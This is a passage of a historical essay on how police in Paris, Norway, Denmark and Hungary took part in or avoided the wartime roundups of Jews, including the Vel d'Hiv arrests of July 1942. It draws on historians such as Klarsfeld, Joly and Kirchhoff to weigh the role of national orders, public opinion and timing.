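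The number of roundups may in turn have depended on the help available. On 27 August Belgian policemen were to make up about two fifths of Holm's force, not counting the Belgian gendarmes he had also called in. The next night he left the arrests entirely to the Belgian policemen.

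## Why did French police carry out the Vel d'Hiv roundup?

The Germans staged a mass roundup in Brussels with their own men, but they could not have done so in Paris. About 200,000 Jews had lived in and around the city before the war. The Germans had only a few hundred policemen available for an operation that needed thousands, the historian Serge Klarsfeld notes in *French Children of the Holocaust*. On 16 and 17 July 1942 the Paris police made the arrests for them. They seized almost 13,000 people, mostly foreign and stateless Jews and their children, and took the families to the Vélodrome d'Hiver, an indoor cycling arena known as the Vel d'Hiv. It was the largest roundup in western Europe during the war, according to *The Vel d'Hiv Roundup* (2022), a CNRS News interview with the historian Laurent Joly.

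Unlike the police in Antwerp and Brussels, Paris policemen had orders from their own state, whose police chief had agreed to the arrests two weeks before the roundup.

### What Bousquet wanted from the Germans

René Bousquet, a 33-year-old official, had taken charge of the Vichy police in April 1942 under Pierre Laval, the head of government. He spent weeks negotiating with Karl Oberg, the SS general who commanded the German police in France, and Helmut Knochen, who ran the Sipo-SD there. He wanted them to recognise the authority of the French police in the occupied zone, so that French policemen would take orders from French superiors. He also wanted to weaken rival Vichy bodies, especially the Commissariat-General for Jewish Affairs, now led by the antisemite Louis Darquier de Pellepoix.

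In June the Germans demanded 40,000 Jewish men and women of working age for deportation, and on 30 June Eichmann came to Paris to plan the deportation of all the Jews in France. He wanted trains to leave almost daily, beginning with the occupied zone, as Klarsfeld describes.

Bousquet met Oberg, Knochen and two other SS officers on 2 July. Oberg began by telling him that the Germans had read his proposals for a police agreement with interest but were still studying them. The arrest of Jews was the last item on the agenda, after police schools, railway security and the Paris fire brigade.

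Prompted by Marshal Pétain's questions, Laval had proposed through Bousquet that German police make the arrests in the occupied zone and that French police arrest only foreign Jews in the south. Bousquet said that the French did not object to the arrests themselves, but that it would be "embarrassing" for French police to make them in Paris. Knochen replied that Hitler had insisted on a definitive solution of the Jewish question and would show no understanding if the French government obstructed it. Bousquet then agreed that French police would arrest foreign Jews in both zones, in whatever numbers the Germans wished. In return, the Germans would not insist on arresting French Jews "for the moment".

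Klarsfeld calls this a surrender to a clear threat. Joly (2023), in *Anatomy of a historical falsification*, acknowledges the pressure but considers the agreement a political choice. He argues that Vichy did not use its legal objections because it wanted to be rid of foreign Jews. It could have cited the Hague Regulations, or pointed out that nothing in the armistice entitled the Germans to demand women and children for deportation. Knochen's threat was also vague, and he badly needed the Paris police. Bousquet might have lost his police agreement by refusing, but the minutes record no specific penalty for France.

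The police historian Jean-Marc Berlière argues that Bousquet had virtually secured autonomy for his police by then and was bargaining to protect French Jews. Oberg's opening remark contradicts the first claim. The second is partly right, since Bousquet did get French Jews left out for the time being. But Joly's reading fits the whole meeting better, because the Germans were withholding the agreement Bousquet wanted most.

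### Laval and the children

The next day Laval gave his fellow ministers a misleading account. He said that Germany meant to create a Jewish state in eastern Europe and that it would be no dishonour to send foreign Jews there one day. He added that he was only taking a census and was not asking for a decision. Pétain thought that the distinction between French and foreign Jews was fair and that the public would understand it. Rayski (2012), in *16 et 17 juillet 1942 La rafle du Vélodrome d'Hiver*, notes that the ministers held no discussion. On 4 July Bousquet told Knochen that Pétain and Laval agreed to the removal of all stateless Jews from both zones as a first step.

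The Germans had not yet asked for children. The crematoria at Auschwitz were still under construction, so the SS wanted only adults of working age. But Theodor Dannecker, Eichmann's representative in Paris, reported to Berlin on 6 July that Laval had proposed deporting children under 16 with their families from the unoccupied zone, and that the question of Jewish children in the occupied zone did not interest Laval. Laval told the cabinet on 10 July that he had acted from humane motives, so that children could accompany their parents.

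Laval's indifference to the children in the occupied zone is hard to reconcile with concern for families, even if keeping families together might have seemed humane to someone who believed in a Jewish state in the east. Most of these children were also French. Joly finds that over three quarters of the children targeted in Paris were French citizens. Many foreign parents had used a 1927 law to declare their children born in France to be French.

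### The accord of August 1942

Bousquet did not get his written agreement until after the roundup. Notes in the French police archives show that the negotiations continued for weeks. EHRI's *Négociations franco-allemandes* lists a 27 July note to Oberg from Jean Leguay, Bousquet's delegate in the occupied zone, and a 13 August note from Oberg. According to EHRI's *Application en zone occupée de la loi du 23 avril 1941*, Bousquet also drafted a note to Oberg on 5 August about applying Vichy's April 1941 police law in the occupied zone, but never sent it.

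Under the accord, the Germans recognised the French police as a force under its own chiefs. French policemen would no longer have to choose hostages for the Germans. The Germans also promised to take no reprisals against people in French custody. In exchange, the French police agreed to fight communists and saboteurs. People who attacked German personnel still came under German justice.

This gave Bousquet the recognition he had asked for. But his men now had to do police work that the Germans would otherwise have had to do themselves, and they had carried out the July roundup before he had anything in writing.

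### The card index

The Paris police could prepare the roundup within days because they had been registering Jews at local stations since October 1940. André Tulard, a police official, used the registrations to build an index of about 600,000 cards, as Mémoire d'Auschwitz (2022) describes. Its four sections were arranged by name, address, occupation and nationality. Cards for French Jews were blue, and those for foreign and stateless Jews were orange or beige, so a clerk could separate them quickly.

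The Paris police had also used their index to arrest foreign Jews before July 1942, but they had not taken women and children. In May 1941 they summoned 6,694 foreign Jewish men for an "examination of their situation" and arrested the 3,710 who came. The legal basis was Vichy's own law of 4 October 1940, which allowed prefects to intern foreign Jews. In August 1941 French police and German military police arrested more than 4,000 Jewish men in Paris over several days.

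For the July roundup the police used a separate "control file", which they had compiled in late 1941 on Dannecker's orders. Clerks at the Paris Prefecture of Police took out 27,400 cards. According to extracts from Joly's book in APHG's *Errements administratifs*, a sheet for history teachers, they worked so hastily that 2,500 of the cards were for people already under arrest. The cards of men interned since May 1941 did not show where the men were, so policemen went looking for them at home. Someone later pencilled notes such as "unknown at this address" on the cards.

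The German goal was 28,000 arrests, close to the number of cards. Joly puts the number of people sought at about 35,000, including children.

### The orders

A joint commission of German and French officials began planning the roundup on 7 July. It was first set for 13 to 15 July, but the Germans let the French postpone it for fear of unrest on Bastille Day, 14 July. Émile Hennequin, the director of the municipal police, sent out detailed orders on 13 July. The police had to report the number of arrests every hour and leave "sensitive cases", such as British and American Jews, out of the roundup, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Vélodrome d'Hiver (Vél d'Hiv) Roundup*.

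The orders about children contradicted each other. The instructions of 12 July, which the policemen carried with them, required children to go with their parents unless a relative not liable to arrest was staying in the home, such as a grandmother over 55 or a French brother or sister over 16. But the circular of 13 July, for the commissioners who ran the police stations, ordered the arrest of all children under 16 with their parents and mentioned no exception.

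Several commissioners decided to release children if a relative could take them in. Joly thinks the leaders of the municipal police probably agreed to this. The contradiction gave commissioners a way to spare some children without openly disobeying an order. In the provinces, police arrested about a thousand stateless Jews at around the same time but took no children.

### 16 and 17 July

The arrests began at about four in the morning on 16 July. The Prefecture had mobilised 4,500 policemen, according to the Mémorial de la Shoah's *Commemoration of the Vel D'Hiv roundup of 16 and 17 July 1942*. They included 1,600 arrest teams, each with one man in plain clothes and one in uniform. Each team took the people it found to a local assembly point. APHG's *Rafle des 16 et 17 juillet 1942* lists town halls, schools, a fire station, a gymnasium and a garage among them. The police then took families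 to the Vel d'Hiv, and single people and couples without young children to the camp at Drancy.

By eight o'clock the police were reporting that many Jewish men had left home the evening before. The police stopped for the day at three in the afternoon with 11,363 prisoners, and on the 17th they arrested only about 1,500 more. The total that afternoon was 12,884 (3,031 men, 5,802 women and 4,051 children).

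Many accounts instead give a total of 13,152, which Klarsfeld calls the final count. It includes the 8,160 people held in the Vel d'Hiv and the 4,992 taken to Drancy. The additional 268 people were arrested after the main operation ended. Herszkowicz (2025), in *Rafle du Vel' d'Hiv'*, gives 13,152 as the total up to 20 July. Police stations kept the cards of people who had not been at home, and special teams kept going back to their addresses for weeks. Joly found that this quieter search led to another 1,200 arrests by the end of August, bringing the total to about 14,000.

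### Why most people escaped

The police caught only about 37 per cent of the 35,000 people they were looking for. Outdated cards explain little of this shortfall. There were 27,400 cards for the 35,000 people, which suggests that the cards covered only adults. If so, the police found only about 35 per cent of the adults, even excluding the 2,500 people already in custody.

Warnings had a much larger effect. Some came from individual policemen and others from the Jewish communist resistance, which distributed a leaflet telling Jews that a mass deportation was coming and that they should not wait at home. Adam Rayski, who helped lead that resistance, argues that those who escaped did so above all through their own courage, though he also stresses that they relied on Parisians who took them in. He had reason to emphasise the resistance's part, but the number of men who had left by the morning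 of the 16th supports his account.

The warnings were less effective at protecting women and children. Earlier roundups had taken only men, so many families assumed that women and children were safe, and only the men hid. The police caught almost twice as many women as men.

Concierges also strongly influenced whether the police found a family. Paris buildings did not display tenants' names, so policemen had to ask the concierge where a family lived. Concierges had collected the quarterly rent on 15 July, so they knew who was at home. Some lied to the police and said a family had left. Others urged the police to search again because they thought someone was still hiding.

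### How the policemen behaved

To study the policemen, Joly read about 4,000 files from the post-war purge, in which the authorities investigated Paris police employees accused of collaboration. Only 150 dealt directly with the roundup and its aftermath. They contain policemen's explanations, statements by victims and concierges, and copies of arrest reports. The files are not a representative sample, because a policeman whom nobody accused had no file. The accused also had strong reason to exaggerate the help they had given victims, but some of their stories can be checked against other people's statements in the same files.

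According to the files, some policemen were zealous, while others used what freedom they had to let people go. Jenny Plocki, then 17, escaped with her younger brother from a holding centre at Vincennes, on the edge of Paris. Several other survivors have spoken of a policeman who looked away. Théophile Larue, a Paris policeman, warned his Jewish neighbours before the roundup and arranged false papers and their escape to the south. Yad Vashem France's *Désobéir pour sauver* (2020) counts 54 French policemen and gendarmes whom Israel's Holocaust memorial has recognised for saving Jews, and says that thousands more people in Paris would have been arrested without police warnings. More officers surely helped than have been recognised, since a warning passed on the evening before left no record.

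Arrest rates also varied by area. The police arrested 27 per cent of the foreign Jews on their lists in central Paris, 36 per cent in the outer districts and 42 per cent in the suburbs. Joly thinks the policemen's conduct partly explains this. A team that wanted to spare someone could accept a concierge's word that a family was away, while a more determined one could search the building or return later. The quality of the addresses and the reach of the warnings probably varied too, so the rates do not directly measure how willing the police at each station were.

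Most of the policemen still followed orders. Despite warnings and some policemen's leniency, the teams made more than 11,000 arrests in eleven hours. No German soldiers accompanied them, so the immediate pressure came from their own force, as it did in Amsterdam.

Their superiors showed the clearest zeal in the record. On 17 July the Germans discussed with French officials what to do with the 4,115 children in the Vel d'Hiv. Darquier, who hated Jews, proposed placing them in children's homes around Paris. But Leguay, Tulard and François, another senior official of the Prefecture, repeatedly asked for the children to be deported with or after their parents. They argued, among other things, that it would be difficult to look after the children for long. Klarsfeld, who describes the meeting in detail, thinks antisemitic ideology had little influence on the police officials. If he is right, they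 wanted the children deported largely to avoid the trouble of looking after them.

The Prefecture had prepared the arrests in far more detail than the detention. A social worker who visited the Vel d'Hiv saw sick children, overflowing chamber pots and only two doctors. After several days the police moved the families to the camps of Pithiviers and Beaune-la-Rolande, south of Paris. They separated the parents from their children and sent the parents to Auschwitz first, leaving more than 3,000 children behind. Berlin approved the children's deportation in August, and French police put them on trains with adults they didn't know. About 3,000 French children arrested in the roundup died this way, and only about a hundred of all the people arrested survived.

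### Why the mass arrests slowed

Bousquet kept his agreement with the Germans for the rest of the summer. Between 6 and 15 August the French police handed over 3,456 people from internment camps, according to a police summary in Jewish Virtual Library's *Vichy France*. Late that month they carried out another large roundup in the unoccupied zone. On 31 August the writer Paul Morand wrote in his diary that Bousquet had boasted of eliminating thirteen thousand Jews and said he would keep going.

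By then public opinion was turning against him. The Prefecture had noted in July that Parisians considered the arrests inhumane, and in August prefects reported widespread shock. Yad Vashem attributes the public condemnation mainly to the sight of women arrested with their babies. Laval and Pétain had expected people to accept the arrest of foreigners, but most people had pictured recent refugees. Many of those arrested had lived in France legally for years, and their children went to French schools.

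Church protest grew in the same weeks. On 22 July France's cardinals and archbishops sent Pétain a letter about the arrests and the treatment of people in the Vel d'Hiv. On 23 August Archbishop Jules-Géraud Saliège of Toulouse publicly condemned the roundups. A week later a Christian group in Lyon led by the Jesuit Pierre Chaillet hid 84 Jewish children whom the prefect had mistakenly taken off a deportation list. Vichy ordered the prefect to put them on the next train, but the group refused to give them up, as Klarsfeld relates. Church opposition mattered more to Vichy than a protest from the left would have, because the regime relied on Catholic support.

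When Vichy suspended the large-scale arrests that September, Laval also asked the Germans to stop deporting naturalised Jews. Joly attributes Vichy's retreats mainly to public opinion and the course of the war. The war became more important in 1943, but it can explain little of the September decision, because Germany had not yet suffered its major defeats in North Africa and at Stalingrad.

The Paris police continued to arrest smaller groups. According to a police list in Jewish Virtual Library's *Arrest Operations in France*, they arrested Dutch, Bulgarian, Yugoslav, Baltic, Romanian and Belgian Jews in September 1942, and Greek Jews in early November. In February 1943 they again arrested Jews of all these nationalities, now without any age limit. The list also suggests that the arrests slowed. In November 1943 the police had still not carried out October orders to arrest Jews from Hungary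 and several other countries. The last entry is for Polish Jews in February 1944.

The agreement of July 1942 also limited what the French police would do. By the end of 1942, many of the foreign Jews they could easily find were gone or in hiding, so another mass roundup would have had to include Jews with French citizenship. Vichy had not protected all Jewish citizens, as the Paris children show, but it resisted their mass arrest. In *Rapport Knochen*, from early 1943, Knochen complained that Bousquet personally was obstructing measures against French Jews and that Pétain would threaten to resign over their deportation.

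The Germans therefore pressed Vichy to strip naturalised Jews of French nationality, so that the police could arrest them as foreigners. Laval signed such a measure in the summer of 1943 but abandoned it in August, after the Allies landed in Sicily and Mussolini fell. The Germans did not retaliate, because they still needed French cooperation. Joly argues that Vichy could have refused more easily in July 1942, when it still had a fleet, an empire, an army of 100,000 men and an unoccupied zone. Instead, about 36,000 people, almost half of all the Jews deported from France, were sent to Auschwitz over the next four months.

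## Why did Norway, Denmark and Hungary turn out so differently?

The Paris police made the July 1942 arrests because their own government had agreed to them. Police in Norway, Denmark and Hungary also took orders from national superiors, but those superiors wanted different things. Norwegian police rounded up the country's Jews for deportation. Danish police took no part in the German roundup of October 1943, and many officers helped people escape it. In Hungary, gendarmes deported about twice as many people in eight weeks as the Germans took from France, Belgium and the Netherlands in the whole war.

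### Norway

About 2,200 Jews lived in Norway in 1942. The authorities first acted against them in May 1940 by confiscating their radios, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Norwegian Jews and the Holocaust*. On 20 January 1942 the Ministry of Justice, by then controlled by Quisling's party, ordered Jews to go to the nearest police or sheriff's office and have their papers stamped with a red J. After the rubber stamps were ordered, a company made them, the central bank paid 469 kroner for them, and the post carried them to every police district in the country, according to Statistics Norway's *Jewish persecution during World War II*. In February everyone whose papers had been stamped with a J had to fill in a form headed "Jews in Norway".

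Late that October, a guide taking Jewish refugees to Sweden shot dead a Norwegian border policeman on a train, which gave the authorities a pretext to begin the arrests. On 25 October Karl Marthinsen ordered local police throughout the country to arrest all Jewish men over 15. Marthinsen headed the State Police, a political force that Quisling's party had created in 1941 and filled largely with its own members, but many of the men who received his order were ordinary policemen. They made the arrests the next day. Jewish women had to report daily to a police station, and the state confiscated all Jewish property, as Humanity in Action describes.

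A month later the Germans had a ship ready, the Donau, and wanted the women and children as well. Knut Rød, who ran the State Police in Oslo, planned the operation at very short notice. He was a lawyer who had joined the police in the 1920s and risen through the detective branch. He assembled about 300 men, including State Police, ordinary detectives and members of the party's uniformed organisations, among them the Hird, Quisling's stormtroopers. He requisitioned about a hundred taxis. In the early hours of 26 November the teams drove from address to address and delivered the families to German guards at the quay. After the war Norwegian courts twice acquitted Rød.

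The Donau left that day with 529 Jews on board, according to the Royal Court of Norway's *A dark day in Norwegian history* (2017), though Humanity in Action gives the number as 532. The oldest was 81. They went by train from the port of Stettin to Auschwitz, and nine survived. Quisling's ministers met the same day and discussed working hours during the Christmas holidays and other trivial matters, according to Science Norway's *As Norwegian Jews were being deported, the Quisling government discussed working hours*. In all, four ships carried 773 Jews out of Norway, more than a third of those in the country, and fewer than 40 came back.

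Most of the others escaped to Sweden, around 900 of them with help from resistance networks that led small groups through the border forests. The October arrests had warned them, and they had a month to act. But many women probably hesitated to leave while their husbands were in custody, and they had to report every day, so the police would soon notice if they left.

*La destruction des Juifs de Norvège (1940-1945)* attributes the deportations partly to Norway's Nazi-inspired government and partly to how well German and Norwegian offices complemented each other. The Germans provided the ship and the destination, and Norwegians provided the lists and most of the manpower. The Norwegian state also took most of the victims' property. Norwegian church leaders protested on 10 November, more than two weeks before the ship, the Donau, sailed. Similar protests had swayed Vichy that September, but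 Quisling depended on the Germans and was already in open conflict with the Norwegian churches.

### What Danish cooperation protected

Until August 1943, Denmark's elected politicians followed a policy of cooperation, which they preferred to call negotiation. The legal historian Ditlev Tamm explains in *Fem mørke år fyldt med moralske dilemmaer* (2023) that Denmark was to govern itself, and in return its authorities would help find solutions whenever Danish and German interests conflicted. The ministers mainly wanted to keep Danes under Danish police and courts.

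In return, the Danish authorities accepted laws they disliked. In December 1940 the Germans arrested a Danish lieutenant colonel named Ørum for agreeing to serve the British, and demanded a severe sentence, if possible death. The following month Denmark introduced penalties of up to life imprisonment for such acts. A Danish court could then try Ørum, and it sentenced him to life.

The communists fared worse. When Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, it demanded the internment of leading Danish communists. Danish police arrested them, using a list the police had compiled themselves. According to Tamm, many policemen found this unpleasant but did it. No law allowed the arrests, so the president of the Supreme Court persuaded the new justice minister, Eigil Thune Jacobsen, that one was needed. A law of 22 August 1941 banned all communist activity and legalised the internments two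 months after they had begun.

Denmark also protected foreign refugees poorly. According to Tamm, it expelled between 100 and 200 German emigrants to Germany, continuing its pre-war practice. The historian Hans Kirchhoff writes in *Holocaust i Danmark* (2013) that the authorities sent about twenty Jewish refugees back to the Gestapo in the early years of the war, and that most of them died.

The Danish government, however, would not bargain over Danish Jews. It told the Germans that Denmark had no "Jewish question", a phrase the Dutch secretaries-general had also used in August 1940 while accepting the ban on appointing Jews. Danish ministers also warned the Germans several times that they would resign if Germany imposed anti-Jewish laws. As a result, Jews in Denmark did not have to register, wear a star or give up their homes and businesses, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial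 Museum's *Denmark*.

The threat worked because Germany stood to lose an arrangement that let it hold Denmark with very few officials and receive large food deliveries without using force. Kirchhoff finds that word of the threat reached Berlin. At the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, held to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, German officials agreed to postpone action in the Nordic countries because it would cause trouble. Ten months later they went ahead in Norway, where the government was willing to help.

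Kirchhoff concludes that cooperation protected the Danish Jews, but he also stresses that it gave Germany economic and political support in a war whose outcome would decide Denmark's freedom.

### The permanent secretaries' plan

By the summer of 1943 strikes and sabotage had made the arrangement hard to maintain. The Germans' demands included the death penalty for sabotage. The government refused and resigned, and on 29 August the German army declared martial law. The permanent secretaries, the ministries' top civil servants, now ran the country. They agreed with representatives of the courts and a committee of nine members of parliament that each ministry could issue decrees. Judges would treat these as laws unless they conflicted with the Danish sense of justice. The permanent secretaries could still discreetly consult the country's leading politicians, unlike the Dutch and Belgian secretaries-general,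 whose ministers had gone to London.

The change immediately endangered the Jews, because no government was left to threaten resignation. On 8 September Werner Best, Germany's plenipotentiary, proposed in a telegram that Germany should now deal with the Jews while martial law lasted (Jewish Virtual Library, *Best Proposes the Persecution and Deportation of Danish Jews*). Hitler agreed. Best then asked for another fifty security policemen and a ship that could hold at least 5,000 people (Jewish Virtual Library, *Ribbentrop to Hitler Concerning Deportation of Danish Jews*). The army was unenthusiastic, and warned in a message of 20 September that there might not be enough police to arrest about 6,000 people and that the operation would heavily burden the troops (Nuremberg documents, Harvard Law School).

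The Germans also lacked a register of Jews like the Dutch and Belgian ones. On 31 August three armed men forced clerks at the Jewish community's offices to hand over its records, according to a contemporary JTA report, *Gestapo Arrests Danish Professors for Protesting Against Deportations of Jews*. The Danish police reported the raid to the German commander, who said he knew nothing about it.

Nils Svenningsen, director of the Foreign Ministry, was the leading figure among the permanent secretaries. On 25 September he advised Jewish representatives against a mass flight to Sweden because it might provoke the Germans. Three days later Georg Ferdinand Duckwitz, a German shipping attaché close to Best, told Danish politicians that the roundup was about to begin. Svenningsen then proposed that the Danish authorities themselves intern the Jews in Denmark, hoping the Germans would give up the deportation.

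His colleagues argued fiercely about the plan. A large majority supported it on humanitarian grounds, arguing that a camp in Denmark would be far better than one in Germany or Poland. A minority objected that the state would be locking up people who had done nothing wrong, and worried about the effect on the Danish population and on Allied opinion. Kirchhoff calls the majority's reasoning the ethics of the lesser evil. It closely resembles the argument that led Belgium's secretaries-general to keep the register of Jews.

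The majority had a better case than the Belgians had in 1940, because they faced an imminent deportation and could not yet know that Sweden would take everyone or that most Jews would get there. But they had a recent warning that the Germans could easily seize a camp full of Jews. Danish police had placed the communists in Horserød, a Danish camp, and on 29 August the Germans had taken it over with the prisoners inside. Thune Jacobsen had raised the communists' situation at the last cabinet meeting, on 28 August, and none of his colleagues had answered him.

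Svenningsen put the plan to Best on the night of 1 October, when the German operation was already under way, and Best turned it down. Kirchhoff points out that the plan failed because the Germans opposed it, not because Danish officials had rejected it. If Best had accepted, Danish policemen would presumably have had to collect the Jews, and Denmark's place in the history of the Holocaust might be very different.

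### The roundup of October 1943

By that night most Jews had left their homes. Danish politicians had passed on Duckwitz's warning to Jewish leaders, and it spread within days through congregations, workplaces and neighbours. The German police searched without Danish help, under orders not to break into locked flats, and caught fewer than 300 people.

The escape across the Øresund, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, took about three weeks. On 2 October Sweden publicly offered to receive all the Jews from Denmark, about 6,000 by its estimate, and newspapers throughout Stockholm supported the offer, according to JTA's *Swedish Press Backs Offer to Receive Danish Jews; Deportation Shits at Copenhagen* (1943). Doctors hid people in hospitals, and fishermen took them across at night, usually for a fee and sometimes a large one. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Danish Jews Escape*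 puts the number of Jews who reached Sweden at about 7,200, and the museum's *Rescue of Danish Jews, fall 1943* adds close to 700 non-Jewish relatives.

The Danish police helped the refugees escape largely by not doing their usual work. They were supposed to guard the coast against illegal departures and could have stopped many boats. Instead, many policemen and coast guards ignored the departures, and some warned fishermen about German patrols or escorted refugees to the harbours. The risk was fairly low because no Danish superior was pressing them for arrests, whereas policemen in Amsterdam and Paris had to defy their own chiefs to do something similar.

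German restraint mattered at least as much. German forces intercepted no refugee boats at sea, and one unusually zealous Gestapo officer on the north coast accounted for a large share of the later arrests. Historians disagree about why. Tatiana Berenstein argues that Himmler and Eichmann lacked the police for a mass deportation, so they deliberately frightened the Jews into leaving for Sweden. Kirchhoff thinks that Best asked for the deportation to please Berlin after his policy failed in August, but obstructed it because he needed the permanent secretaries to go on working with him. Kirchhoff's explanation fits Best's position better, because Best could govern Denmark only through its officials. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Danes Help Jews Escape to Neutral Sweden* also describes him as having second thoughts about the political consequences.

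In *The Flight of the Danish Jews in 1943*, Robert DeLong objects to the usual word "rescue". Historians call similar events elsewhere "escapes", and he argues that "rescue" hides the decisions that Jews themselves made that autumn. One was to ignore Svenningsen's advice to stay.

The Germans deported about 480 people to Theresienstadt, a ghetto and camp in occupied Bohemia. Danish officials kept asking about them, and in November Eichmann agreed with Best that none of them would be sent on to the extermination camps. Food parcels from Denmark kept many of them alive, and about nine in ten survived. In Copenhagen the welfare authorities looked after the belongings of those who had fled, whereas a government office in Norway had spent the previous winter selling the household goods of the deported.

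### Hungary

Eichmann came to Budapest in March 1944 with a staff of no more than 65, including drivers and clerks. Another 500 to 600 German security police were spread across the country. Hungary had at least 760,000 Jews, by far the largest surviving Jewish population in Europe.

Until then the Hungarian government had refused to deport the country's Jews. From 1942, the regent, Miklós Horthy, and his prime minister, Miklós Kállay, told the Germans that the fate of Hungary's Jews was a domestic matter and that losing them would damage the economy, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Holocaust in Hungary*. After the German occupation of 19 March 1944, Horthy replaced Kállay with the pro-German Döme Sztójay and gave the new government a free hand on Jewish matters. László Endre and László Baky, both fervent antisemites, became state secretaries at the Interior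 Ministry, with Endre in charge of local government and Baky in charge of the police and gendarmerie.

The ministry needed only about five weeks to prepare. On 4 April Baky told mayors and village authorities to obtain lists of all local Jews within 48 hours. Three days later he and Endre sent every mayor and every police and gendarmerie command a secret decree stating that the government would soon "cleanse the country of Jews". City police and rural gendarmes were to take Jews from their homes to ghettos and camps, while local officials sealed the houses and listed their contents. Endre wanted to start in Budapest, but Eichmann persuaded him to begin in the north-east, far from the capital, where the Jews were less assimilated and the nearby front provided an excuse.

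Surviving files from Ungvár, now Uzhhorod in Ukraine, show how the decree worked in one city. Twenty-one teams of two policemen and two municipal employees emptied the Jewish homes. Almost 17,000 Jews from the city and surrounding villages ended up in a brickyard and a timber yard. The authorities had intended the brickyard for 20,000 people, but it had one well and two latrines when the city's chief doctor inspected it. He asked for water and sanitation. The mayor wrote to the interior minister that disease now threatened the Christian population, and asked him to have the Jews taken away urgently. The files contain no sign that any official doubted or disapproved of the operation itself.

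The same reasoning sped up the deportations across the region. The first plan, from late April, was for one train a day, carrying 3,000 people. After touring the overcrowded camps, Endre and Eichmann decided this was too slow, and the final timetable had four trains a day. Police officials in Paris had made much the same argument about the children in the Vel d'Hiv.

The gendarmerie did most of the work of deportation. It was a disciplined, well-paid force whose men patrolled the villages in pairs and swore a personal oath to Horthy. Lieutenant Colonel László Ferenczy, its liaison officer with Eichmann, directed the operation with German advisers, moving his headquarters from zone to zone. Gendarmes searched the prisoners, tortured many of them to find hidden valuables, loaded the wagons and guarded the trains as far as Kassa, near the border, where the Germans took over. At a meeting on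 12 May, officials heard that a wagon could hold a hundred people if necessary and that those who could not endure it would die.

Yad Vashem's *Gendarmerie, Hungarian* puts the force at only 3,000 to 5,000 men, but the gendarmerie's superintendent told the cabinet in June 1944 that he had 20,000. His figure is more credible, since the gendarmerie already had about 12,000 men in the 1920s and later had to police much more territory. He also told the cabinet that he had needed to discipline only three of his men over the deportations.

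Between 15 May and 9 July, 147 trains carried about 437,000 people out of Hungary, most of them to Auschwitz. The SS murdered about 330,000 of them on arrival.

### How Horthy stopped the deportations

In June news of the gas chambers reached the international press through two prisoners who had escaped from Auschwitz. The Pope, the king of Sweden and President Roosevelt sent appeals or warnings to the Hungarian government. The Allies had landed in Normandy, and the Red Army was destroying the German front in Belarus. Horthy complained to Sztójay about the cruelty of the operation, but at first he asked only for exemptions for converts and for Jews with useful skills. On 26 June he told his ministers that he wanted the deportations to stop. They continued because he had not yet ordered a halt.

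Horthy acted when his own rule seemed to be in danger. Under the pretext of a flag ceremony, Endre and Baky had brought more than 3,000 gendarmes to Budapest to round up the capital's roughly 200,000 Jews. Horthy's circle heard rumours that Baky would also use the gendarmes for a coup. On 5 July Horthy called in an armoured regiment. That night an army escort brought the gendarmerie commanders to the palace, where they received orders to leave the city, and they obeyed.

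Horthy ordered a halt to the deportations at about the same time, on 7 July according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The museum attributes his decision to Germany's military decline, the international threats and pressure from his own circle. The trains ran for two more days because the interior minister, Andor Jaross, allowed the deportation of about 24,000 people from the towns around Budapest. Some of the gendarmes who had just left the capital on Horthy's orders took part.

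After that Eichmann could do very little. He deported about 2,700 people from two internment camps in July, but the Germans did not have enough men to deport the Jews of Budapest and insisted that the Hungarians do it. At the end of August, after Romania changed sides, Himmler himself suspended the deportations to avoid losing another ally.

This makes it hard to argue that Horthy had been powerless in the spring. If he had refused in March, the Germans might have deposed him, but they had kept him in office because ruling through him took fewer troops. Without him, they would have needed another way to command 20,000 gendarmes.

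### Distance, timing and earlier laws

Some of Denmark's advantages had nothing to do with its officials. The Øresund, which separates Denmark from Sweden, is only a few kilometres wide at its narrowest point, most Danish Jews lived in or near Copenhagen, and there were fewer than 8,000 of them. Hungary's Jews were surrounded by Germany's allies and German-held territory, so a warning would have done little to help a village family escape. But Norway also bordered Sweden and had far fewer Jews than Denmark, and it still lost more than a third of them, compared with about 6 per cent in Denmark, because police in Norway caught many people before they could reach safety.

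Timing also made a difference. In the autumn of 1942 a Norwegian policeman could still expect Germany to win or at least to stay. A year later few Danes did. Sweden had also become more willing to take in Jewish refugees, which helped the Danish Jews. Before the war, Swedish students had marched to keep ten Jewish refugee doctors out of the country. Kirchhoff traces the change in policy to Swedish outrage at the deportations from Norway and to Sweden's wish to improve its standing with the Allies.

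Hungary deported its Jews last of all, when Germany was plainly losing the war. The prospect of defeat influenced people who expected to answer to the Allies, such as Horthy. It did not slow Endre or Ferenczy, and nothing suggests that it made village gendarmes hesitate.

Earlier national laws help explain the lack of hesitation in Hungary. Its parliament had limited the number of Jewish university students in 1920, and between 1938 and 1941 it passed three major laws that restricted Jews' work and eventually banned marriage with non-Jews. In the summer of 1941 the gendarmerie helped round up some 20,000 Jews without recognised citizenship for expulsion to occupied Ukraine, where the SS shot most of them. By 1944, Hungarian officials were used to treating Jews as a separate legal category. Denmark, by contrast, passed a law against racial incitement in 1939, which its government had proposed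 in order to protect Jews from Nazi propaganda.

But Norway shows that such a habit was not essential. When the war began, it had no anti-Jewish laws in force. In 1851 parliament had removed the constitutional clause barring Jews from the country, and Quisling restored it only in March 1942. The Donau sailed just ten months after the order for the J stamp.

### Who gave the police their orders

The three countries differed most clearly in the orders their police received. In Norway, the orders to arrest Jews came from Norwegian officials whom a collaborationist party had put in charge. In Hungary, they came from a ministry that the lawful head of state had allowed to act. Danish police received no such orders, and they knew that their government had opposed anti-Jewish measures for more than three years.

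We can't be sure that the Danish police had stronger principles than police elsewhere, though some of them certainly took risks. In 1941 they arrested communists without any legal basis when Danish ministers wanted it done. Communists were unpopular and Germany was winning, so those arrests are not an exact guide to how the police would have treated Jews in October 1943. No one can know how many Danish policemen would have refused an order to collect Jews for internment that month, because Best's answer to Svenningsen meant that they never received one. By September 1944 the Germans trusted the police so little that they dissolved the force and deported many of its members to concentration camps.

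Hungary comes closest to a test of how much orders mattered, because the gendarmes and most of their officers stayed the same while the orders changed. The gendarmes deported Jews from the provinces when the Interior Ministry told them to, and left Budapest when Horthy ordered them out. Horthy's protection of the Jews in Budapest ended on 15 October 1944, when he announced a ceasefire with the Soviet Union and the Germans forced him out and installed the Arrow Cross, Hungary's fascist party. Within a week the new government had ordered Jews in Budapest into forced labour, and on 6 November it began marching them towards the Austrian border.

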